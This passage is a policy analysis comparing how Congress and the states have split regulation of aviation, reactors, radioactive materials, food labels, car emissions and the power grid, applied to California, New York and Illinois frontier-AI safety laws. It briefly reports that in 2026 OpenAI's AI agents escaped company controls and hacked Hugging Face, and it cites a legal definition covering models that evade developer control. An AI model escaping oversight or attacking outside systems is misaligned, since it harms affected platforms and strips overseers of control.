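Public health is a closer comparison than firefighting. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises* studied how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention adapted the Incident Command System. In the first days of an outbreak, scientists may not know what the disease is or how it spreads, so finding out is a large part of the response. Investigation would also be a large part of the response if an AI agent behaved unexpectedly inside a power company's network. The people best able to explain the behavior might work for the agent's developer, which would have a commercial interest in what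 they find.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report from the think tank CNAS by Egan, Michaels and Withers, proposes ways for the federal government to prepare for AI incidents. AI companies would help update federal cyber response playbooks and join regular exercises with government and nonprofit groups. The report also recommends contingency plans for particular AI risks and a formal review after each serious incident. State emergency managers would need to take part in the exercises, or they could be as unprepared as the Mississippi officials were in 2005.

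Exercises would be most useful if they included ambiguous cases, such as a stolen AI model that nobody has used yet. Officials might then discover that they disagree about whether such a theft is an emergency before a real one happens. Governors and federal leaders could settle some of these cases in advance by listing the events that would trigger a joint response, but they would first have to agree on its goal.

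## Federal statutes that divide the work with the states

Emergency procedures and grant conditions do not change either government's legal powers. Congress can change those powers by statute, and has done so for several new technologies since the 1950s. These statutes follow four main designs.

| Design | Example | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | What states keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
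| Exclusive federal control | Aviation, reactor safety | A federal agency | The same agency | Related work, such as emergency planning near reactors | Nobody else can act if the agency is slow or mistaken |
| Federal rules with state enforcement | Nutrition labels | Congress and a federal agency | Federal and state officials | The power to pursue violators | States can't fix a weak or outdated rule |
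| One permitted exception | Vehicle emissions | A federal agency, plus California if it gets a waiver | Each enforces its own rules | California's own standards, which other states may copy | The exception depends on who holds power in Washington |
| Delegation to qualified states | Radioactive materials in hospitals and industry | A federal agency, with states adopting compatible rules | The state | Licensing, inspection and penalties | State offices run short of money and trained staff |

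The rules for the electric grid don't fit neatly into any of the four, because an industry body drafts them.

### Planes and reactors

Congress created a single aviation agency in 1958 after the midair collisions of that decade. Flight rules have to be the same for everyone, because two pilots on a collision course need to know which of them will turn. In 1978 Congress loosened federal economic regulation of airlines and barred states from making rules on airline "rates, routes, or services," which kept them from bringing back the kind of regulation it was removing.

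Exclusive control works badly when federal agencies can't do the whole job, as stadium owners found when they asked for help against drones.

The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting nuclear power and keeping it safe. Worries about safety grew after a fatal accident at the SL-1 reactor in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown at Fermi Unit 1 in Michigan in 1966. Congress responded by creating a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. The NRC keeps two inspectors on site at every commercial nuclear plant, which few states could match. But the earlier history shows the risk of sole federal authority, because no state regulator can step in if the only regulator has a reason to go easy on the industry.

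States still do a lot of work related to nuclear reactors. Pat Mulligan described this work for the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, an association of radiation officials, at the NRC's *Meeting with the Organization of Agreement States* (2026) in June. State utility commissions judge whether a new plant makes economic sense, some states study possible sites, and state and local officials plan for accidents. Mulligan argued that these planners need to understand the risks of new reactor designs, and asked the NRC to share its risk assessments and join in exercises. State emergency managers would ask the same of a federal AI regulator, even if Congress gave the states no say over the models.

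### Food labels and Vermont

Food companies began lobbying for a national nutrition label in the late 1980s, when many states were considering their own labeling bills. The George H. W. Bush administration at first doubted that Congress needed to override the states, but it changed its position after legislators combined tough federal rules with state enforcement.

The weakness of this arrangement is that states depend on the federal government to keep the rules up to date. If new research showed that the label left out something important about diet, a state could enforce only the old label until federal officials changed it.

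Vermont started a second fight over labels in 2014, when it passed a law requiring food producers to label genetically modified food. In 2016, less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a federal statute that barred state labeling requirements and replaced them with a far weaker national standard. No other state had a labeling law in force at the time.

Connecticut and Maine had also passed labeling laws for genetically modified foods, which would take effect if enough other states did the same, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that industry worried more about the content of Vermont's rule and the prospect of many states copying it than about Vermont itself. They also point to a broad expert consensus that the foods posed no additional risk, which made the label easy to attack as misleading.

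They draw three conditions from this case for when it makes sense for Congress to override an outlier. The state's rule must be unusual, have real flaws, and be likely to become the national standard in practice. The second condition is the hardest to apply to AI security. Experts largely agreed about modified food, but they disagree about how dangerous frontier models are, so a rule that some consider flawed may be one that others consider a minimum precaution.

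Vermont got Congress to act, but the resulting law was weaker than the state wanted. A state that passes a strict law hoping to prompt a federal one runs the same risk, because it can't control what Congress replaces it with.

### California's exception for car emissions

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Carmakers had opposed the limits. Once the limits were in place, according to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the companies argued that California's situation was unusual and didn't justify federal rules or rules in other states. They began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered rules too.

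Congress authorized federal emissions rules in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but it let California, which already had rules, seek a waiver to set its own. A 1977 amendment let other states adopt California's standards but not write their own. Fu and Phillips-Robins observe that industry learned it could tolerate two standards but not more.

This design keeps one policy experiment running alongside the federal program and limits how many versions of a car a company has to build. Its weak point is that California needs a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for new standards. The statute requires the EPA to grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults, such as a lack of "compelling and extraordinary conditions" to justify separate standards for California. In practice, the EPA's decisions have changed with the presidency. The first Trump administration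 withdrew a waiver covering greenhouse gases and electric cars in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

The latest dispute concerns California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035, for which the EPA granted a waiver in December 2024. In May 2025 Congress voted to cancel that waiver and two others for heavy vehicles. It used the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber overturn a recent agency rule without the 60 votes that most Senate legislation needs. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate's parliamentarian had both concluded that the act did not apply to these waivers. President Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day, arguing that Congress had misused the act.

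When Congress overturns a rule this way, the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a new law authorizes it, so a later EPA might be unable to restore the waiver as it did in 2022. Carmakers plan models years ahead, and these reversals make it hard for them to know which standard their cars will have to meet. If Congress gave one state a similar exception for AI, it could avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the exception into the statute rather than relying on a waiver that a federal agency could grant or withdraw.

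### States that qualify to regulate radioactive materials

Section 274 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hand over authority for many radioactive materials to a state that shows it can do the work, so the NRC doesn't have to license every hospital that uses a radioactive drug. Kentucky became the first of these Agreement States in March 1962, according to the NRC's *Agreement State Program*. Connecticut became the 40th in September 2025 (ExchangeMonitor, *Connecticut becomes the 40th NRC agreement state*, 2025). Indiana became the 41st under an agreement that took effect on September 30, 2026 and covers about 213 licenses (*Indiana Becomes 41st Agreement State, Takes Over Radioactive Materials Oversight*, 2026).

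States do most of the licensing of radioactive material. The NRC's *Results of the Annual Count of Active Radioactive Material Licenses* (2026) shows that Agreement States administered 14,916 of the country's 16,740 licenses, or 89 percent, in March, before Indiana became an Agreement State.

#### Getting in

A governor must certify that the state has an adequate program and wants the responsibility. The NRC must then find that the program adequately protects public health and is compatible with its own. If both conditions are met, the statute requires the NRC to sign the agreement. In the NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026), for example, staff assessed Indiana against 28 criteria on matters such as employees' training, inspection schedules and the legal power to enter a licensee's premises. Indiana planned the equivalent of four full-time professional and technical staff, or about one for every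 53 licenses. Its employees had gone along on NRC inspections, and its supervisors each had at least five years' experience in radiation protection.

A state's program is compatible with that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it creates no conflicts, duplications or gaps that would disrupt regulation nationally. The NRC decides for each of its regulations how closely the states must match it. Indiana incorporates many of the NRC's regulations by reference, but reviewers still found several inconsistencies, which the state promised to fix in its next round of rulemaking.

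The NRC keeps authority over nuclear power plants, federal agencies and tribal lands, and over quantities of nuclear material large enough to sustain a chain reaction. It also keeps responsibility for national security. The agreement covers no power plants, although Governor Mike Braun said it would mean "more reliable and affordable power for Hoosiers."

#### Staying in

According to the NRC's *Integrated Materials Performance Evaluation Program*, teams of NRC and state employees review each program every one to five years, depending on its past performance. They examine staffing, the quality of inspections and licensing, and how the state handled accidents and complaints. A board of senior NRC officials, with a representative of the Agreement States, then decides whether the program is adequate. The NRC's own materials program goes through the same kind of review, and in June 2026 the states'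 organization was preparing to help lead it.

The NRC can respond to a weak program with closer monitoring, then probation and eventually suspension or termination. It first used probation in August 2013, against Georgia (NRC, 2013). GPB's *Feds Put Georgia Inspectors On Probation* reported that auditors had found too few staff there in 2008 and later found weaknesses in training. Mississippi became the second state on probation in September 2022. The NRC lifted the probation in December 2023 after the state made significant progress, but kept the state under heightened oversight, with calls every two months.

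Mississippi's recovery suggests that graded oversight can repair a program without ending it. Georgia's case is less reassuring, because five years passed between the first finding and probation. Termination is also a weak threat against the largest states, because the NRC would have to take back their licenses. California alone had 1,563 in March, which would have increased the NRC's own total of 1,824 by 86 percent.

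The main weakness of the design is a shortage of money and staff. Sarah Sanderlin, who chairs the Organization of Agreement States, told the NRC in June that many states lack staff, training and expert knowledge. Some state employees work in their spare time as paid contractors for other states' programs, which Sanderlin doubted was sustainable. A course on medical uses had moved online, so some new inspectors finished it without having seen the kind of facility they would inspect. States will also have more rules to write, because President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025 and the Agreement States will have to update theirs as needed to remain compatible.

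This model suits a technology that thousands of local organizations use. An inspector in Indianapolis can visit an Indiana hospital more easily than one from Washington can, and the same would be true for inspecting how a hospital or water utility uses AI. The model would be less useful for frontier developers, since there are few of them and most states would have none to inspect.

### How the electricity industry's voluntary rules became law

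Because electric utilities share a grid, a failure on one company's lines can cut off power hundreds of miles away. In 1965 a failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people without electricity in Canada and the northeastern United States. Utilities responded in 1968 by setting up a council to write common reliability standards, and the council later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Compliance was voluntary, and *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) notes that the system relied entirely on peer pressure and mutual self-interest.

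By the late 1990s NERC itself wanted the standards to be mandatory. Congress and federal regulators had opened the industry to competition, and a company under pressure to cut costs had more reason to neglect maintenance that mainly protected its neighbors. NERC, the Energy Department and a broad group of companies agreed on the text of a bill in 1999. One of the hardest points was how to balance state and federal responsibilities. Members of Congress put the text into several bills, none of which passed.

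#### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, the largest blackout in North American history hit eight states and Ontario, leaving up to 50 million people without power, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It caused about $10 billion in economic losses. Investigators traced its start to the area served by FirstEnergy, an Ohio-based utility. OGJ's *Task force* (2004) listed the causes as operator error, poor line maintenance and a lack of reactive power, which keeps voltage stable. Trees had touched power lines, and operators didn't know enough about their own system's condition to respond in time or warn neighboring operators.

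The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) concluded that the blackout could have been prevented. Companies had violated NERC's voluntary standards, which contributed directly to the blackout. The report's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, using the industry's text almost word for word.

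The industry had agreed on the text four years before the blackout, so Congress had a bill ready to pass. Without the blackout, Congress might have kept failing to pass it. The case is also strong evidence against relying on voluntary rules alone. Utilities had more reason than most companies to want their competitors to behave safely, because they shared a grid that a NERC president later called "only as strong as its weakest link." They also had 35 years to make peer pressure work.

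#### Who does what

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission, chose NERC in 2006 as the body that writes the mandatory standards. A new standard takes several steps, which FERC describes in a public guide:

1. FERC orders NERC to address a problem, or someone else asks for a new standard.
2. A NERC committee appoints a team of technical experts, who write a draft in meetings that the public may watch.
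3. Ten groups vote on the draft, including generators, transmission companies and large customers. It needs a supermajority.
4. NERC's board approves the standard and sends it to FERC.
5. FERC takes public comments and decides whether to approve the standard. If it does, the standard becomes binding.

FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it can't write one. The statute also requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, though not to NERC's view of how a standard affects competition. FERC influences standards mainly by ordering NERC to address a particular problem by a deadline. It has often done this, sometimes ordering changes to a standard while approving it. In its first big decision, it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC proposed (FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System*, 2007).

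Six regional bodies do most of the enforcement under NERC's supervision. They audit companies, make spot checks and receive companies' reports of their own violations. A company can ask FERC to review a penalty before it takes effect. In 2005 Congress allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and adjustments for inflation had raised the limit to $1,584,648 by 2025. FERC says a penalty must be reasonably related to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over possible violations connected with a 2008 blackout.

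States keep control of local distribution lines, and they mostly decide where transmission lines go and whether a region has enough power plants. NERC's standards can't require anyone to build a plant, so a utility could follow every federal standard and still lack enough electricity on a cold night because its state had planned badly.

#### Whether it worked

Contact between trees and power lines has not caused a cascading blackout since the law passed. The worst outage from such contact in that time, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers and spread to only one neighboring system. First and Faugust, both lawyers at FERC, acknowledge that this record may reflect either the standards or "sheer luck." Large cascading blackouts were also rare before 2005, so two decades without one from this cause is encouraging but doesn't prove that the standards work.

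The record on operators' awareness is worse. Operators' failure to understand what was happening in their own systems was a cause of the 2003 blackout, and it contributed to blackouts in Florida in 2008 and the Southwest in 2011, after the standards had become mandatory. An auditor can easily check a rule about trees by flying along a power line, but can't so easily tell whether control room staff will understand an emergency. AI security would involve both kinds of rule. An inspector can confirm that a developer encrypts a model's files, but would find it much harder to confirm that staff would recognize a model behaving dangerously.

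#### Objections to letting industry write the rules

One risk is that companies will write rules they already meet. In 2006, FERC warned that a standard must not simply reflect the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. The supermajority vote lets companies hold out for weaker language, and households have no voting group of their own. FERC can reject standards and demand new ones, but this limits the risk only if its staff know enough to see what is missing.

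Industry has complained of the opposite problem. Companies argued that FERC gave too little weight to NERC's expertise, and the dispute became bitter for a time. Small city-owned utilities objected that a broad definition of the grid would impose heavy costs on hundreds of them, even though they barely affected reliability, and FERC dropped that definition for the time being. Early enforcement was also so rigid that, as First and Faugust put it, "every violation demanded a novel." NERC later switched to a system that focuses on serious risks.

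Setting standards is also slow, because drafting, balloting and federal review all take time. Many wind and solar plants, for example, connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters, and some of these plants shut down together after an ordinary fault elsewhere. By the time FERC brought more of them under the standards, it could cite at least a dozen NERC reports of such events. Registering these plants raised the number of companies on NERC's list to more than 1,800, from the usual 1,200 to 1,400. First and Faugust think NERC needs to move faster as threats change, including threats from hackers.

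A similar body for AI could use frontier developers' technical knowledge, which few governments have. But NERC's voters represent varied interests across a large industry, including customers that suffer when a supplier fails. Frontier AI has only a few large developers, so a vote among them could give two or three companies control over the rules. Congress would need to give seats to outside security experts and to the businesses and governments that a stolen model could harm. It would also need to let a federal agency write a rule itself if the body missed a deadline.

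### When Congress replaces state law

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that when Congress has overridden state technology laws, it has usually done so to prevent conflicting rules in a national industry, restrain an outlier state, or use federal expertise. They also draw several lessons about how Congress comes to override state laws, and the cases above mostly support them.

When Congress overrides state rules, it typically replaces them with a federal one. It did so for car emissions, nutrition labels and labels on genetically modified food, though the federal rule that replaced Vermont's law on modified food was weak. The 1978 airline law is a partial exception. Congress barred state rules on fares and routes while cutting back its own, leaving both largely to competition. But federal safety rules remained, and travelers could see the price of a ticket and choose another airline. People can't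 protect themselves from a stolen AI model by choosing another company, so the airline law is a poor precedent for removing state AI security rules without replacing them.

Major preemption laws have also tended to be bipartisan. A Democratic Congress and a Republican president agreed on nutrition labels, and a Republican Congress and a Democratic president agreed on genetically modified food. The Clinton administration had largely adopted the industry's text on electricity before George W. Bush signed it into law. The 2025 votes against California's car waivers were much more partisan, especially in the Senate, and states sued within hours of the signing. The next Congress is less likely to undo a law that passed with broad support, whether or not the law is wise.

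The lesson about timing is less reliable. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for a federal law is after conflicting state laws start to multiply but before they become entrenched. By then, industry may fear many state rules more than one federal rule, which makes a compromise with supporters of regulation possible. The laws on cars and nutrition labels fit this account well, but those on reactor safety and electricity don't, because accidents and blackouts drove them more than conflict among states did. Fu and Phillips-Robins acknowledge that responses to a crisis don't fit neatly into their categories.

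Looking mainly at cases where Congress acted also makes action seem more likely than it is. By 2025, for example, Congress had not passed a national consumer privacy law to replace the many state laws. Legislators who wait for the ideal time to pass a bill may miss their chance.

Congress can also legislate in stages. It legislated on aviation in 1958 and 1978, and on car emissions in 1965, 1967 and 1977. For AI, Fu and Phillips-Robins suggested in September 2025 that Congress begin with national security risks and perhaps with transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers at model developers. They thought overriding all state AI law was probably unnecessary at that point, partly because few states were regulating developers and those states' bills had similar requirements.

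### The single-regulator bottleneck

Companies that want a single federal regulator may regret getting one, since Fu and Phillips-Robins warn that a sole regulator can become a bottleneck for new inventions. They note that critics accuse both the NRC and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing innovation far more than safety requires. Trump's order to rewrite the NRC's regulations shows that this complaint has reached the White House, though it doesn't establish how much of the delay was excessive.

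Fusion energy is a useful comparison because Agreement States can license fusion machines under their existing radiation programs. Washington and Massachusetts have licensed companies to build facilities that test their designs, and Tennessee expected to license a commercial prototype by the end of 2026. The NRC did not publish its draft fusion rules for comment until February 2026. Beth Shelton, a Tennessee official, told the commission that states had already tested the drafts on real applications and that this had improved the drafts. Sanderlin said the Agreement States are currently the experts in this field.

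Companies could therefore start building before the federal rules were final, and the NRC could learn from the results. This supports shared authority better than the general argument that states can test policies, because these states worked within a federal program that reviews their competence. But they still had to decide how to charge fees and train inspectors for the new machines, and a state program with four employees can cause delays too.

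Delay also has a different value in AI security, because the whole purpose of a review may be to hold back a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Holding back a safe model for six months is still a drawback. Congress could limit needless delay by setting a deadline for the federal agency and letting a qualified state carry out the review under the same federal standard if the agency missed the deadline.

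## State safety laws for frontier AI

Congress has not passed a law dividing authority over frontier AI between the federal government and the states, and three states have passed their own safety laws. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) both take effect on January 1, 2027. The three laws mainly require developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. None sets technical standards for models or requires state approval before a company releases one.

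### California's SB 53

The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company qualifies if it has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Computation used for later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26 threshold.

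A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

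The law doesn't specify how strict the framework must be, but the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework. This gives companies an incentive to publish fewer detailed promises, because they could pay a penalty for breaking any of them.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause, in a single incident, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage, excluding falls in share prices. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

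California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the law would not require a developer to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied a model and kept it for later use.

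The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's yearly revenue. It applies only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general or a federal authority.

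### How New York and Illinois copied the text

The first version of New York's law went further than California's. It would have barred the release of models that posed an "unreasonable" risk of deadly or costly incidents, as Fu and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it lacked "adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 replaced the original text with one based on California's SB 53.

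The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definitions, its ten framework topics and its rule about share prices. It drops the original bill's ban on releasing risky models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee the law and receive developers' reports. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill had given the attorney general access to developers' full safety plans. Some of New York's rules are stricter than California's. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic.

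Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) combines California's definitions with New York's 72-hour deadline and registration form, including its request for three contact people. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

All three laws use the same thresholds for frontier models and large frontier developers. They differ in the following ways.

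| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Safety framework | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Same topics, "in detail" | Same as California |
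| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, plus a share of the office's costs | Every year, plus a share of the agency's costs |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Power to write rules | Only to accept federal reporting standards | Broad | None stated |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York |

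In every state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. New York's law applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so it covers a Texas developer that sells its model to New Yorkers.

### Accepting a federal standard instead

Each state's law lets developers follow a federal standard in place of some or all of its requirements. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that tells the office it will follow the designated standard, and does so, complies with California's reporting rules. If it breaks the federal standard, it also violates state law.

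New York has almost the same clause, but developers must send the state a copy of each federal report. Illinois will accept a federal standard in place of its entire act only if the standard also requires comparable independent audits.

These clauses could reduce duplicate reporting without Congress overriding any state law. They would work best if Congress set a short deadline. A federal rule with a 15-day deadline could satisfy California but probably not New York or Illinois, which allow only 72 hours.

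California and Illinois have also prevented their cities from adding rules. California's SB 53 overrides local laws from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois made regulation of frontier models an exclusive state power. Both legislatures evidently accepted the case for uniform rules within their states, even though they didn't wait for national rules.

### Do the three laws conflict?

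Law firms disagree about how well the laws fit together. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) described Illinois as adding to an "emerging patchwork." Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and said they had effectively created a national compliance standard. The texts of the laws mostly support the second description.

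The three states impose many of the same duties. All require a framework on the same ten topics, a yearly review of it, publication of any important change within 30 days, and the same kind of report with each new model. They also ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk and let developers redact trade secrets and security details. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the California and New York frameworks identical, although New York's demand for detail could prove important.

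Where the duties differ, a developer can satisfy all three states by meeting the strictest version. A report filed within 72 hours also meets California's deadline, and a framework detailed enough for New York also satisfies the other two states. Illinois requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments, and a company can post the same file for everyone. Registration, fees and audits are extra work, but no state forbids what another requires.

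The texts of the three laws contain no true conflict. A conflict could arise if one state required a developer to publish something that another state required it to keep secret, but all three laws allow developers to make redactions needed to comply with any state or federal law.

The better complaint is duplication, since a developer will have to deal with three offices and pay two sets of fees. The offices may also interpret the same words differently. If New York considered an event a critical safety incident and California did not, a developer could obey both by reporting it only to New York, but its lawyers would have to track each office's views.

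In early September 2025, before a governor had signed any of the three laws, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not occurred. They warned that it still could, citing New York's proposed ban on risky releases among other examples. Fifteen months later, developers face obligations in three states, but New York has dropped the ban and the laws have become more similar. Michigan and Massachusetts have also considered bills built around published safety frameworks, which CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* takes as a sign of emerging consensus.

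California lawmakers introduced several AI bills in December 2026, on the first day of the new legislative session (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), SB 27 would limit how much computing power developers may devote to AI research and make them wait before using new models for that research, while SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, endorses SB 27 because he thinks AI may soon be able to improve itself and federal action is unlikely to come in time.

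A developer could obey SB 27 without breaking New York's or Illinois's law. But it would be hard to slow research in California without delaying the models that people everywhere use. If the bill passed, one state would set the pace of a national industry, which is a much stronger reason for Congress to intervene than differences in reporting deadlines.

### What compliance costs

Nobody appears to have measured what any of the three laws costs developers. Rinehart (2025), in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, looked at estimates for other rules, including changes to California's consumer privacy law, and warned that the total burden of AI regulation could reach billions of dollars. But Rinehart also called such estimates "notoriously unreliable," and they were published before any of the three laws passed.

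In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that many state AI bills, including ones in California and New York, would impose costs far beyond the state's borders that outweighed the local benefits. Both worked for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. They were predicting the effects of proposed laws, and New York later rewrote its bill.

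The additional cost of a framework may be modest for companies that already had one. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had adopted such frameworks voluntarily. Some better cost figures should appear soon, because New York and Illinois will charge developers for the cost of running their programs, and companies will start paying auditors in 2028. The staff time added by the laws will be harder to measure, because companies would probably do much of the same safety work without them.

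### What SB 53 has produced so far

California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the state is doing, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports.

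The most visible result has been the frameworks, which vary in quality. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes the one from Elon Musk's xAI as barebones, with only a cursory, general account of how the company reduces risk. Competitors' frameworks are typically much more detailed. Because SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail, Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match them.

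The law's definition of an incident also proved too narrow in an early case. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped the company's controls and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, told Pho's news outlet that Newsom should have signed the 2024 bill.

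New York and Illinois copied this definition, so a similar hack might fall below their thresholds too. New York's office may be able to fix this itself, because it can consider additional reporting requirements. California's office has no such power under SB 53. The state's technology department must recommend updates to some of the law's definitions each year, but the definition of an incident is not among them.

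In August, OpenAI asked for amendments to SB 53 that would "expand safeguards" (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, the state set out next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Legislators are reconsidering what should count as a catastrophic risk, less than a year after SB 53 took effect (Lost Coast Outpost, *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?*, 2026). One of December's bills, AB 1, co-authored by the speaker of the state assembly, would build on SB 53.

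SB 53 has therefore been more useful so far as a source of lessons than for enforcement, which is partly what its designers intended. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that the law relies on companies to design their own safeguards and publish evidence about them, so that governments can write better rules later. Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a critical first step but want California to improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

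*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would have to depend on news stories, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

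### Can states do this work?

Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues that even well-written state laws can't do what a federal program could. The federal government has far more money and expertise for complicated regulation, and its agencies have decades of experience writing detailed technical rules. New York has some power to write rules for frontier developers, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the US Commerce Department could. Constitutional limits on laws that burden interstate commerce might also restrict what states can do.

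Bullock's main example is Illinois's audit requirement. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence." It bans financial ties between auditor and developer and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and Illinois has no explicit power to write more detailed rules or to license auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by being lenient, with only the possibility of a later lawsuit to discourage developers from hiring the most lenient ones.

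Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether a developer complied with the law and followed its own framework, and they assess its internal controls. They don't have to judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a vague one could pass its audit every year while doing little about the danger.

Even so, the audit is the only one of the three states' main tools that provides an independent check. An auditor in Illinois will see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report, which officials in other states can read.

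Supporters of the state laws can reply that Congress had years to act and did not, so the choice so far has been between state rules and none. The states also supplied much of the text that Congress is now considering. Bullock finds that some of the transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, come almost word for word from SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft closely follows the state laws on frameworks, transparency reports and incidents. The draft also drops the requirement that an incident cause actual harm, so Congress may avoid a weakness that all three state laws share.

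Bullock accepts much of this reply. He calls the state laws groundbreaking and notes that states have found it much easier than Congress to pass laws on frontier AI. He opposes the House draft in its current form because it would block stronger state laws for three years. He treats his argument about capacity as a reason to build a federal program, not to stop the states.

Federal resources also help only if officials use them. Bullock points out that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who would oversee the program, has generally been skeptical of concerns about AI safety. States can acquire some expertise of their own. New York and Illinois will have money from developers' fees, and one of *Trust but Verify*'s thirteen authors has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A few good hires could improve how a state reads frameworks and incident reports, but they would not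 be enough to license a national auditing industry.

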